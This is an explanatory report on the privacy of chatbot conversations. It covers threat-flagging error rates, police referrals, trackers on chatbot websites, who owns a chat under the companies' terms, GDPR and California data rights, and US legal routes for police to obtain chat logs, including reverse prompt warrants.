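where p is the share of messages that are threats, s is the share of threats that the software catches, and f is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags. In the example, p is 0.000001, s is 1 and f is 0.001. Because f is a thousand times larger than p, the false alarms swamp the threats even though the software misses nothing.

Human reviewers can improve on this. Suppose they recognize 95% of the real threats and also mistake a small share of the harmless messages for threats:

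| Stage | Real threats | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Users send | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Software flags | 1,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Reviewers pass on, if they misjudge 1% of the harmless ones | 950 | about 10,000 |
| Reviewers pass on, if they misjudge 0.1% | 950 | about 1,000 |

If the reviewers misjudge 1% of the harmless messages and the company reports everything they pass on, more than nine in ten reports will be wrong. At 0.1%, about half will be wrong. Reading the flagged messages at one minute each would take nearly 2,100 people working eight hours a day.

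Unlike the system in this example, real systems can look at a user's behavior over weeks, which reveals more than a single message. Someone like Zhou also writes many threatening messages, so the software has several chances to flag him, but no software catches every threat. A company can catch more of them by making its filter more sensitive, but if that raised the false-alarm rate in the example from 0.1% to 0.2%, reviewers would have another million messages to read every day.

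OpenAI makes about two referrals a day to the police, so almost nothing its users write leads to one. It is impossible to tell from that number alone whether the company misses many dangerous people or there are few to find.

### Should companies report more users?

The best argument for reporting more users is that the company may be the only one that knows about a plan. Zhou's former girlfriend had his anonymous messages but could not see what he was telling ChatGPT. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a dozen people at OpenAI had read the user's conversations and some were worried, but nobody in the town could act on what they had read. Banning a user protects the company's service but not the person under threat. Reporting also puts a copy of the user's words in a police file, which can survive even if the user deletes the chat.

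Mistaken reports harm the people reported. An officer who expects to find an armed man may treat someone who made a stupid joke as dangerous. The Brazilian farmer spent almost two months in custody over words whose meaning his lawyer disputes. Even if the company doesn't report a flagged conversation to the police, the user loses privacy, because someone reads the conversation and the company may keep it after the user deletes it.

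Wider reporting might also make people stop asking for help. Someone with violent thoughts who would never act on them may find it easier to tell a chatbot than a doctor, and the chatbot can urge them to see one. If they expect a visit from the police, they may tell nobody. OpenAI accepts a version of this argument for self-harm, citing privacy as its reason for not calling the police. Al-Sibai, writing in Futurism, described users' anger when people noticed that OpenAI was scanning chats and might report users. This anger is weak evidence of what people will later hold back, and a company that would rather not take on the work of reporting also has a reason to cite the fear of losing users' trust.

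If companies sent more of their software's flags straight to the police, officers would mostly visit harmless people. The Tumbler Ridge case better supports lowering the threshold for the final decision, after several trained people have read the whole conversation and some of them want to call the police, which would add far fewer reports. Companies could also include the chatbot's replies in each report, so that the police and later a court could judge the whole exchange.

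### Reading to improve the product

Besides safety teams, companies have other people check and rate chats to improve their models, and Google sends some chats to outside reviewers.

In September 2026, two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI over this kind of review. They filed a proposed class action, so they need a judge's permission to sue on behalf of many other users. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that "strangers" at third-party companies review millions of conversations without users' consent and that OpenAI misled people about how private their chats are.

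The complaint raises the question of whether someone who leaves OpenAI's training setting on has also agreed to let a person at another company read their chats. Many people probably assume that training involves only computers. The woman who wrote about her biopsy result might not mind software adjusting its weights after processing her message, but she might mind very much if a contractor read it.

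### Advertising and trackers

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that they do not share conversations with third-party advertisers or sell them data. A company can still use chats to choose ads itself, as OpenAI's European policy allows. Microsoft's Copilot also carries ads.

Advertising also gives companies a reason to add trackers to their sites. A tracker is code from another company that reports what visitors do, so that advertisers can choose ads for them or see whether they bought something after viewing an ad. In *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues tested the websites of 20 popular chatbots in April 2026 to find out what trackers receive.

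The researchers, at the University of California, Davis, opened a new account on each site and typed the same prompt, "pregnancy test near me," chosen because it combines a health question with a hint about location. They recorded everything the browser sent until the chatbot finished replying. They searched this traffic for the prompt, words from it, the chat's title and web address, and the user's name and email address. They also searched for scrambled forms of each item, since sites often encode data before sending it. They used Chrome, so Safari and Firefox users may expose less because those browsers have built-in tracking protection that Chrome lacks.

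Seventeen of the 20 sites, all except Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai, sent information to at least one outside company, and 12 of those 17 contacted advertising services. Gemini's site did send data to Google Analytics, but this didn't count as outside sharing because Google owns both. A smaller company using the same tool would have counted as sharing data with an outside company.

Three less well-known services, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, exposed the most. They sent readable parts of both the prompt and the reply to Microsoft Clarity, along with the user's name and email address. Clarity is a session-replay tool, which lets a site's owner watch a recording of what appeared on a visitor's screen, including the conversation on a chatbot's site.

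Fifteen sites sent out the web address of the chat or a code that identifies it. Neither contains the user's words, but the recipient can use either one to link other information to the same conversation, and anyone with the address may be able to open the chat if the site allows sharing by link. For ChatGPT, the researchers saw an outside company receive an identifier but no text. Claude's site put a word from the prompt in the page title, which went to Intercom, the company that provides the site's customer support window. Intercom also received the user's name and email address, even if the user never opened that window.

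The researchers repeated the test on the seven chatbots that offered a private mode and found no names, email addresses or conversation content going to outside companies. The number of links between a chatbot and an outside company's web domain also fell, from 178 to 13. That drop is less informative than the lack of exposed text, because part of it comes from comparing seven sites with 20 and the researchers left out traffic from before the private chat began.

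The test used one short prompt on each website and excluded phone apps. It also could not detect what a company shares later from its own servers. Copilot, for example, sends its Clarity data through Microsoft's own web address. The results are therefore a minimum for what these sites shared in April, and companies may have changed their code since.

Jazlan and colleagues also read the 20 privacy policies. Eight described the kinds of companies that receive data but didn't name the ones the researchers had observed receiving it. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn named some recipients but left out Microsoft Clarity, the one that received the conversation itself. A user of those services who deleted her chat would have no reason to ask Microsoft about a copy.

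## Who owns a conversation with a chatbot?

Under OpenAI's terms, a ChatGPT user owns her prompts and the chatbot's replies, but this does not give her control of the stored conversation. "Ownership" can mean copyright in her prompts, copyright in the replies, her rights under the contract, or physical control of the copy on OpenAI's servers. Privacy law also gives many users rights over data about themselves, whoever owns the text.

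If a woman asks ChatGPT about her biopsy result and attaches a letter from her hospital, OpenAI has a copy of her message, the letter and the reply. She probably holds the copyright in her message, the hospital probably holds it in the letter, and perhaps nobody holds it in the reply.

The contracts described here are the US versions for personal accounts unless another region is named. The copyright rules are American, and the privacy rights come from the European Union and California, as of late 2026.

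### What the contracts give and keep

The terms differ most in the license, which is the permission a user gives the company to use her content. The table compares OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Google's *Terms of Service* (2026), Meta's *Terms of Service* and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026). SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, runs the chatbot Grok.

| | What the user has | What the company may do | How long the permission lasts |
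|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Her rights in prompts, plus OpenAI's rights in replies, "if any" | Provide, develop and improve its services; train unless she opts out | No end date given |
| Anthropic | The same, but she gets the rights in replies only if she follows the terms | Provide and improve its services and develop others; train unless she opts out | No end date given |
| Google | Her rights in her content; Google "won't claim ownership" of what its services generate | Copy and modify content to run its services and develop new ones | As long as intellectual property law protects the content |
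| Meta (general terms) | Her rights in what she creates and shares | Copy, modify and display content, within her privacy settings | Until Meta has deleted the content from its systems |
| SpaceXSI | Her rights in prompts and replies, but not in system metadata and logs | Use, modify, publish and pass on prompts for any purpose | Forever; she cannot revoke it |

The ownership clause does not determine what the company may do with a chat. OpenAI's *education terms* contain the same ownership sentence as its consumer terms, but they limit OpenAI to using content only as necessary to provide the service. OpenAI can therefore do much more with an ordinary user's chats than with a student's, though both users own the same things. Anthropic's consumer terms let the company train on chats flagged for safety review, even if the user has opted out of training.

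Google's license can outlast the user because US copyright in a person's writing generally lasts until 70 years after the author's death. If a Gemini user died in 2026, the license could run until the end of 2096. The license permits Google to use the chat but does not require Google to keep it for that long, and Google states that the license does not affect the user's privacy rights. The European version of Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) is slightly narrower because it lets Google modify content but omits the US permission to create "derivative works" from it.

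SpaceXSI takes the broadest license, which includes the right to display prompts in public forums. It also claims sole ownership of "Usage Data," which includes diagnostic and technical information. The time of a chat, which mattered in the Missouri car-damage case, might count as Usage Data.

People who use Grok inside the social network X come under X's terms instead. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reports that the 2026 terms count prompts and replies as content that X may use "for any purpose." The headline describes what the license would allow, not a plan to publish private chats.

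Meta has separate terms for Meta AI in addition to its general ones. In *Privacy Matters* (2023, updated November 2025), the company tells users that its AIs may retain and use what they share in a chat. Deleting a chat may therefore not end Meta's permission to use it, whereas deleting a Facebook photo does.

Ownership also brings liability. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined the terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and ChatGPT as they applied to EU consumers in November 2025. Two people independently coded each service's terms, and an adjudicator settled their disagreements. All six companies left rights in prompts and replies with the user and made the user solely responsible for both. If a chatbot falsely accuses a neighbor of a crime and the user publishes the accusation, these terms hold the user responsible, even though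 she cannot inspect the model that wrote it.

All the companies except DeepSeek also forbade users to train models on the replies. Pandit and colleagues argue that such one-sided terms may be unfair under EU consumer law, in which case they would not bind consumers. That depends on how a court reads each clause, so the published terms may not settle users' rights in Europe.

### Why a reply may have no copyright owner

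Copyright protects original wording that a person has written down or otherwise recorded. A long account of an illness qualifies, while a prompt of a few words may be too short. Copyright might help the woman stop someone from publishing her message word for word, but it does not cover facts, so it would not stop them from reporting that she had a biopsy.

The reply is a harder case because US copyright law requires a human author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had tried to register an image with his AI system as its only author. The court did not decide how much a person using AI as a tool must contribute to count as the author. The US Copyright Office had concluded two months earlier that, with current systems, a prompt alone does not give the user enough control to be the author of the result.

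A person can still hold copyright in what she adds, such as her own edits or the way she selects and arranges passages. If she pastes in a letter she wrote and asks the chatbot to correct the spelling, her copyright still covers her writing in the corrected version. But the chatbot's answer to a question she asks may belong to nobody.

This explains the words "if any" in OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms. The companies transfer whatever rights they have in a reply, and they may have none. OpenAI's clause still assures the user that the company will not claim the text against her, but it gives her little protection against anyone else, because the transfer does not cover similar replies that other users receive. ConductAtlas warns that a user could publish text identical to someone else's without being able to claim either version.

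Because a chatbot's replies lack copyright, a company would also have trouble using copyright as grounds for refusing to hand them over as evidence.

### "The user owns it, so the user can demand it"

Suppose the woman with the biopsy result loses access to her account and asks OpenAI for the conversation, arguing that she owns it. She is partly right about ownership, since she probably has the copyright in her message and OpenAI claims no rights in the reply.

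The argument fails at the next step, because owning the copyright in a text does not entitle her to someone else's copy of it. OpenAI is in roughly the position of someone who has received a letter. US law has long held that the writer of a letter keeps the copyright but the recipient owns the paper, and the writer generally cannot demand the letter back.

A contract can assign her the rights in a reply without promising to store it. OpenAI may close a free account after a year of inactivity, with advance notice, and SpaceXSI may delete an account without notice after 120 days. OpenAI also forbids users to extract replies automatically, so she could not write a program to copy her own chats.

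A user who wants her chat records would do better to argue that they contain data about her than that she owns them. That argument works in the EU and California even if she doesn't own the material. A user in France, for example, could ask SpaceXSI for the usage data linked to her account, although the company claims to own it. A request can't recover a chat that the provider has already erased, and her rights depend on where she lives. These rights are for living users. Whether relatives can use a dead person's rights is a separate question, mostly of estate law.

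### Access, erasure and portability

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives users three especially relevant rights, none of which requires them to own the text.

Article 15 lets people obtain a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which can include other people's assessments of them. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that an examiner's comments on a candidate's script are the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a safety score attached to a user's account would probably be the user's personal data. In 2023 the court held that a patient could get a first copy of his medical records for free without giving a reason, even if he wanted them for a claim against his dentist. A chatbot user could make a similar request before suing a provider. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests that abuse the right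 for purposes other than data protection, which might make it harder to obtain records for a lawsuit.

Article 17 of the GDPR lets a person have data erased in certain circumstances, such as when the company no longer needs it or the person successfully objects to its use. A company can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim or has a legal duty to keep it. ConductAtlas considers it an open question whether xAI's irrevocable license remains in force after an erasure request. The license is a weak ground for refusing a request, because Article 17 contains no exception for copyright licenses and a company cannot use a contract to exempt itself from the GDPR.

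De-identified copies are the more serious obstacle, because OpenAI does not delete them and promises not to re-identify them unless the law requires it. The GDPR does not cover truly anonymous text, but a training copy may not be anonymous if its details still point to one person. In that case, a user who can supply enough detail to identify her own chat may regain her rights over it.

Article 20 of the GDPR, on data portability, lets a person take her data to another company in a machine-readable form. It covers only data that she "provided" and that the company processes by automated means under a contract or with her consent. OpenAI relies on its contract with the user when it processes prompts to produce replies, so the prompts should qualify. It is less clear whether the user "provided" the replies, since the model wrote them in response to her.

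California's consumer privacy law also gives people the right to know what information a company has collected about them, to correct it and to have it deleted. King and colleagues list three more rights, including one to limit the use of sensitive information. The right to deletion covers information the company collected from the consumer, with exceptions for purposes such as security and legal duties. Since January 2025, the law has stated that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can reproduce it. This strengthens a user's claim over a trained model, although it is hard to remove one conversation from the model.

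According to ConductAtlas' *User Rights*, OpenAI must respond within 30 days in the EU and UK and within 45 days in California. ConductAtlas' claim that users in most other places depend on OpenAI's goodwill is too pessimistic. King and colleagues count 19 other US states that have passed consumer privacy laws since California's took effect, and many countries outside Europe also have them.

Regulators have begun to enforce privacy law against chatbot companies. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, because it found their answers about their practices inadequate. In April it fined Luka, the US company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly for an inadequate privacy notice. Neither decision settled how much of a conversation a company must hand over on request.

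The nearest Californian example is the $632,500 fine that the state's privacy agency imposed on Honda in March 2025, partly for demanding too much personal information from people who were trying to use their privacy rights. The same law applies to chatbot providers that serve Californians. The US Federal Trade Commission has gone further, ordering three companies to delete both personal data and the algorithms built with it. As of 2025, King and colleagues knew of no such action against a large chatbot developer.

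### Exporting and moving chats

Most users who want a copy of their conversations do not need to make a formal request. In ChatGPT's settings, a button under Data Controls exports the user's conversations and account information. Google offers exports through its Takeout tool.

An export leaves out erased chats and de-identified copies, and probably also safety scores and reviewers' notes. A European user would need an Article 15 request to get the scores and notes. A court may still want the provider's copy because a user can edit the exported file before showing it to anyone.

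Moving to another chatbot has become easier now that Anthropic and Google both have tools for importing memories. The user pastes a prepared prompt into her old chatbot, which lists the memories it has stored about her, and then pastes that list into the new one. The list is the old chatbot's own summary, so it may contain omissions or mistakes. Gemini can also import past chats from an exported file. The old provider keeps its records until the user deletes them, so if a woman moves her biopsy chat from ChatGPT to Gemini, both companies store it until then.

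### Other people in the conversation

The woman's message also contains information about her husband, namely that he does not know about her result. He never agreed to OpenAI's terms. The GDPR gives him rights over data about himself regardless of who typed it, but OpenAI would have to find it among other people's chats. His right to a copy must not adversely affect the rights of others, and OpenAI would have good reason to refuse him because the sentence would reveal what she was keeping from him.

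Companies also collect information about people other than the user more systematically. If a ChatGPT user connects her phone's contacts, OpenAI uploads details of people who may never have used the service and tells her if they later join. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Facebook's privacy policy of December 2025 covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user, including messages she has sent them.

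A chatbot can also produce false statements about someone. OpenAI lets people ask it to correct or remove them, but says it will take into account "the technical capabilities of our models." A stored document would be simpler to correct, since the company could edit it directly.

### Property, rights or duties?

Some people think users should have a stronger form of ownership, including a right to be paid. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Jaron Lanier, Glen Weyl and colleagues argued that technology companies get valuable data from users without paying for it, and proposed that users bargain collectively, much as workers do in unions. Chats fit this idea fairly well, because people put effort into them and companies use them to improve products they sell.

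People can sell property, and they usually accept terms of service without reading them, so a property right might lead companies to add a sentence to their terms in which the user sells her chats in exchange for using the chatbot. X's terms already describe access to the service as "sufficient compensation" for the use of people's content. The legal scholar Pamela Samuelson raised a related problem in *Privacy as Intellectual Property?* (2000). A buyer of property can normally resell it, whereas someone who reveals a secret to one company rarely wants that company to pass it on. It is also unclear who would own the sentence about the husband.

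The European approach avoids some of this by giving people rights that they cannot sign away when they open an account. It suits conversations better, because several people can have rights over the same text without anyone deciding who owns it. But the GDPR does not apply to data about the dead, whereas heirs can inherit property. Treating chats as property might therefore do more for the parents of the 22-year-old who died by suicide, if the company still had his chats.

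Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some online companies should owe their users care, confidentiality and loyalty, as doctors and lawyers do. A chatbot provider with such a duty might have to keep a health conversation out of its advertising system even if the user had clicked "agree." Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit from the same uses of data that harm users. A duty of loyalty would also leave a provider unsure what to do with the young man's last chats, since he had deleted them and might not have wanted his parents to read them.

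## What must the police show to obtain conversations?

US police normally need a warrant to make OpenAI hand over the text of a conversation. They need less than a warrant to find out whose account it came from, and they don't need a judge's approval if the user unlocks her phone and lets them read it. These requirements don't change because the user owns the text.

The law described here is US federal law as of early December 2026, apart from a short comparison with Ireland and Britain.

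### The suspect's own phone

Ryan Schaefer, the Missouri student who wrote to ChatGPT about smashing cars, agreed to let the police search his phone when officers woke him in September 2025, a month after the cars were damaged. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), which describes the case without naming him, adds that he gave them the passcode. The police arrested him several days later because of what he had typed to ChatGPT, and in July 2026 a judge sentenced him to five years of probation, according to Waldvogel and De Vynck.

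The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, so Schaefer could have refused unless the officers had a warrant. Michael Price, the defense lawyers' litigation director, says chats often reach criminal cases this way because "most people consent." In the Washington Post's 12 court cases, many of the transcripts came from searches of users' own devices, according to the Post article carried by the Daily Herald. That fits Price's account, but 12 cases are too few to show how common each route is.

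Police can also search a device without the owner's consent if they have a warrant. Prosecutors obtained the Claude conversations of Bradley Heppner, a financial executive under investigation for fraud, from devices covered by a broader search warrant.

A phone shows both sides of the conversation, unlike the police file on Darren Zhou. But it won't show temporary chats or chats the user has deleted, though OpenAI may still hold either for up to 30 days. The police have to get those from the company.

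### Does the Constitution protect a chat history?

In constitutional law, the police conduct a "search" when they violate an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. They generally need a warrant for a search, which a judge can issue only on probable cause, meaning a "fair probability" that the police will find evidence of a crime in the place they want to search. The warrant must also describe what they may look for. If obtaining a record is not a search, the Constitution does not require any of this.

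Under the third-party doctrine, people lose constitutional privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to canceled checks and deposit slips in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialed phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). It reasoned that customers had taken the risk that the company would pass the information on. Taken literally, the doctrine would cover everything a person types into ChatGPT.

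In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court made an exception. Investigators had no warrant when they obtained seven days of records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that this was a search, partly because the records revealed far more about him than bank slips would, and partly because he had not shared them in the ordinary sense. A phone creates these records whenever it is on, and people can hardly manage without one.

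Chats fit the first of those reasons better than the second. A year of messages about someone's health, marriage and plans reveals at least as much as a week of her movements. But she deliberately types each message and sends it to a company whose software has to process it, so the act is more like handing a deposit slip to a bank.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 29, 2026) weakens that objection. Police investigating a credit union robbery in Virginia had obtained a geofence warrant, which ordered Google to produce data on every phone within 150 meters of the building around the time of the crime. Google had the data from Location History, an optional feature that logged a phone's position about every two minutes. The government argued that the defendant, Okello Chatrie, had given up his privacy by switching the feature on.

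The Court ruled 6–3 that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that almost everything on a smartphone requires a choice of this kind, and that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do." She compared the location log to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are on Google's servers.

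The *Chatrie* opinion never mentions AI. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) concludes that protection now depends on how sensitive the data is and whether the person wanted the company to see or use it. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) calls a chat log "the purest example" of the personal record that Kagan described. Because *Chatrie* concerns location, the paper advises defense lawyers to combine it with *United States v. Warshak*, a 2010 decision in which a federal appeals court required a warrant for the content of emails stored by a provider. *Warshak* binds federal courts in only four states.

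Lawyers will probably argue over whether a ChatGPT user wants OpenAI to "use" her message. She wants its software to process the message so that she gets an answer, but she probably doesn't want its staff to read it. Email providers also run software on people's messages, for instance to filter spam. Kagan still put emails on the protected side, so chats probably belong there too.

On the other side, prosecutors can cite *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. A short question to a chatbot looks much like a search. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, cites *Kurtz* as a sign of how aggressively some courts still apply the third-party doctrine. Colorado's supreme court had found a privacy interest in search history in 2023, but under the state's own constitution.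 However, *Kurtz* came before *Chatrie*, and NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) casts doubt on whether the third-party doctrine can still be applied to digital information in the old way.

As of May 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no federal court that had decided whether chat histories are constitutionally private. In June, Manhattan judge Lorna Schofield told OpenAI not to respond to a demand for Richard Kim's ChatGPT records until she had ruled on his request to block it, according to Lee (2026). Kim, a former chief executive accused of defrauding investors, argued that the demand was too broad and would reveal his discussions with his lawyers. Lee's article, *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*, refers to a subpoena in its headline, but Schofield's order refers to a warrant.

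Schofield then let the warrant stand, though Kim could still object to the use of particular items later. Because prosecutors already had a warrant, the outcome did not depend on whether they needed one. As long as prosecutors keep obtaining warrants for chats, judges will have few occasions to decide that question.

A defendant's chats may be used at trial even if he shows that the police obtained them unconstitutionally. Under the good-faith exception, a court can admit evidence obtained under a defective warrant if the officers reasonably relied on it. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented in *Chatrie*, predicted that because of this exception, the ruling would make no difference to Chatrie's own case.

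### The Stored Communications Act

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, partly because it feared that the Constitution might not protect data held by a computer company. The Act covers two kinds of service, and one company can provide both. An electronic communication service, such as email, lets people send and receive messages. A remote computing service, such as cloud storage, stores or processes data for the public.

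The Act restricts when these services may disclose users' data, and it sets out what the government needs to compel them:

| What the police want | What they need | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, connection times, IP addresses | Subpoena | That the data is relevant to an investigation; no judge has to approve it first |
| Other non-content records | Court order | Specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation |
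| Content | Warrant | Probable cause |

The last row describes current practice. The text of the Act still lets police obtain some stored content with a subpoena or court order. But *Warshak* held this unconstitutional for emails, and large technology companies have generally insisted on a warrant since then.

If the Act does not cover chatbots, it neither stops OpenAI from voluntarily giving a user's messages to the police nor requires the police to get a warrant for them. The user would have to rely on the Constitution and the company's own policy.

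Stanford scholar Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Act does apply. She draws on a paper by surveillance law specialists Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell. Salgado and Pell conclude from the Act's legislative history that a prompt counts as the content of a communication even if no other person receives it. They therefore regard AI companies as at least remote computing services.

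Pfefferkorn adds that courts have for more than 20 years treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication, even though only a computer is at the other end. They have also accepted search queries and text entered in web forms as content. By the same reasoning, she says, both the prompt and the chatbot's reply are content.

Federal agents seem to agree, since their affidavit for a 2025 warrant to OpenAI cited the Act. Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may just have copied the wording from an old template for email warrants. The FBI has also used a warrant to get a known suspect's Grok prompts from xAI, but that warrant is sealed, so its legal basis is unclear.

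The argument against coverage is that a communication service ordinarily carries messages between other people, whereas a ChatGPT user writes to OpenAI's own system. OpenAI is therefore arguably the recipient of the message, not its carrier. Salgado and Pell's reading of the legislative history would defeat this argument only if a court accepted that reading.

A second argument against protection rests on the definition of a remote computing service. The Act protects content held by such a service only if the company holds it solely to store or process it for the customer and has no authority to access it for other purposes. OpenAI may train on personal chats unless the user opts out. A court that read the Act strictly could therefore give more protection to a user who had switched training off than to one who had left it on. Congress is very unlikely to have had that distinction in mind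 in 1986.

OpenAI relied on the Act when it tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge chats sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected the argument on December 3 (Faisal, 2026, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*). She found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, but she did not rule that it doesn't apply. OpenAI or another company could therefore try again with better evidence of how its service works.

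Coverage under the Stored Communications Act would protect users' privacy, but it may also bring a company within reach of other government powers. Pervaiz (2026), in *The Stored Communications Act at 40*, points out that the same two definitions shape Section 702, a law on foreign intelligence surveillance, and the CLOUD Act, which governs access to data across borders.

If police violate the Act but not the Constitution, prosecutors can usually still use the evidence at trial, because the Act provides for damages but not for excluding evidence. A defendant who wants his chats excluded must argue that the police violated the Constitution.

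### What the companies demand

OpenAI's policy on government requests, in effect since January 1, avoids the dispute over the Act (OpenAI, 2026). US agencies need a valid warrant or its equivalent to obtain content, and a subpoena, court order or warrant to obtain any other data. Each request must identify the account "unambiguously" and specify a time period, and OpenAI discloses only the data listed in the legal document.

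OpenAI notifies the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this. It can also withhold notice in exceptional cases, such as an emergency in which notifying the user could put someone in danger. A user who isn't notified cannot challenge the demand in court before the police have her chats. Kim could object because he already faced charges and knew about the demand.

Before they have a warrant, police can stop OpenAI from deleting data. The Stored Communications Act lets an agency ask a provider, without involving a judge, to preserve the data it has. OpenAI does so for 90 days, with a 90-day extension on request. Suppose a user deletes a chat on September 10, 2026, and OpenAI would normally erase it by October 10. If the police send a valid request on October 1, OpenAI should keep the chat until December 30, or until March 30, 2027 with the extension.

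This helps an investigator who acts quickly. The policy is only for government agencies, so a police officer looking into the 22-year-old's suicide could use it, but his parents could not.

In an emergency, the police can ask OpenAI for data without a warrant or subpoena. OpenAI can refuse, but it may agree if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the data is necessary to prevent that harm. The officer has to describe the emergency, explain why there is no time to get a warrant or subpoena, and say how the data would help. These requests are separate from the voluntary reports OpenAI makes about threatening users, which OpenAI initiates itself.

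xAI, now SpaceXSI, has a looser rule. Pfefferkorn quotes its policy as requiring "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant," without reserving content for warrants. This may be only careless drafting, since the FBI did get a warrant for the Grok prompts. But a Grok user cannot tell from the sentence whether a subpoena would be enough to obtain her conversations.

Anthropic says it challenges or rejects requests that are too broad, vague or otherwise legally deficient. Like OpenAI, it notifies users unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency.

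People in the European Economic Area and Switzerland get ChatGPT from an Irish company, OpenAI Ireland. Under the January policy, Irish police need a judge's authorization for any user data, with the same exception for emergencies. US police, by contrast, can obtain a user's name with a subpoena that no judge has seen. Police from other European countries generally have to go through the Irish authorities, although OpenAI Ireland may sometimes accept their orders directly. British users get ChatGPT from the US company, and British police can send some orders directly to American providers under an agreement between the two governments.

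### How often governments ask

OpenAI publishes figures for each half-year:

| | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for non-content data | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Requests for content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency requests | 1 | 10 | 28 |
| Accounts whose content OpenAI disclosed | 17 | 84 | – |
| Accounts whose non-content data OpenAI disclosed | 114 | 307 | – |

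The total rose from 71 to 794 in 18 months. Waldvogel and De Vynck write that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, but that figure covers only content. OpenAI also disclosed non-content data from 307 accounts in that period, and some accounts may appear in both counts.

OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 (83%) of the 75 content requests in that half-year, but only one of the ten emergency requests. The figures do not show why it disclosed nothing in response to the other nine. Some may have come from officers who had time to go to a judge, and others may have concerned accounts that OpenAI could not find.

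Anthropic reported far fewer requests for the second half of 2025, with two for content and 20 for other data. ChatGPT has many more users, which probably explains most of the difference.

Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week, so even 794 requests in six months is a tiny number. The count also excludes chats that police read on a suspect's phone, such as Schaefer's, because the company does not learn of those searches.

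### Searching for the person behind a prompt

In most of these cases the police know whose chats they want. With a reverse prompt warrant, they instead describe a prompt and ask the company who typed it.

The first known federal example came from an investigation of child abuse websites. An undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations had been chatting online with a man who administered several of the sites, but investigators knew only his username. The man mentioned that he used ChatGPT and sent the agent some of his exchanges with it, including one in which he had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*.

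The prompt was unrelated to the crime, but it was unusual enough to identify him. In September 2025, prosecutors obtained a warrant that described him by the prompt, its approximate date (April 18) and ChatGPT's replies. The warrant required OpenAI to disclose the account holder's name, IP addresses and session history for April. OpenAI sent a spreadsheet. The authorities also arrested a suspect. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) identifies the case as *U.S. v. Hoehner*, in Maine.

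*Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) considers this warrant properly drawn. The agents had good reason to suspect one particular person, and two people were very unlikely to have received the same long replies from ChatGPT, which helped protect other users from a false match.

A broader warrant would not have that protection. Suppose someone sets fire to a house and the police ask for every user who typed its address into a chatbot that week. They might find the arsonist, but also a guest on her way to a party there, a delivery driver and a neighbor who was thinking of buying the house. The prompt would be the only reason to suspect any of them. If the police also asked for the rest of each person's chats, they could read about unrelated private matters, such as the neighbor's divorce.

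OpenAI might reject such a request under its policy, which requires the accounts to be identified unambiguously. But a company can change its policy, and a judge's order overrides it. Pfefferkorn also asks to what extent OpenAI can search all its users' chats for a given prompt. The Maine warrant suggests that it can, at least for some text.

Courts disagree about whether broad reverse warrants are ever valid. In 2024 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Smith* that geofence warrants are general warrants, which the Fourth Amendment prohibits because they let officers search people's data without suspecting anyone in particular. The Supreme Court left this question open in *Chatrie* and sent the case back to the lower court. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have held the search unconstitutional. She noted that the officers had first asked for more data on all 19 phones in the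 area and narrowed their request only because Google insisted.

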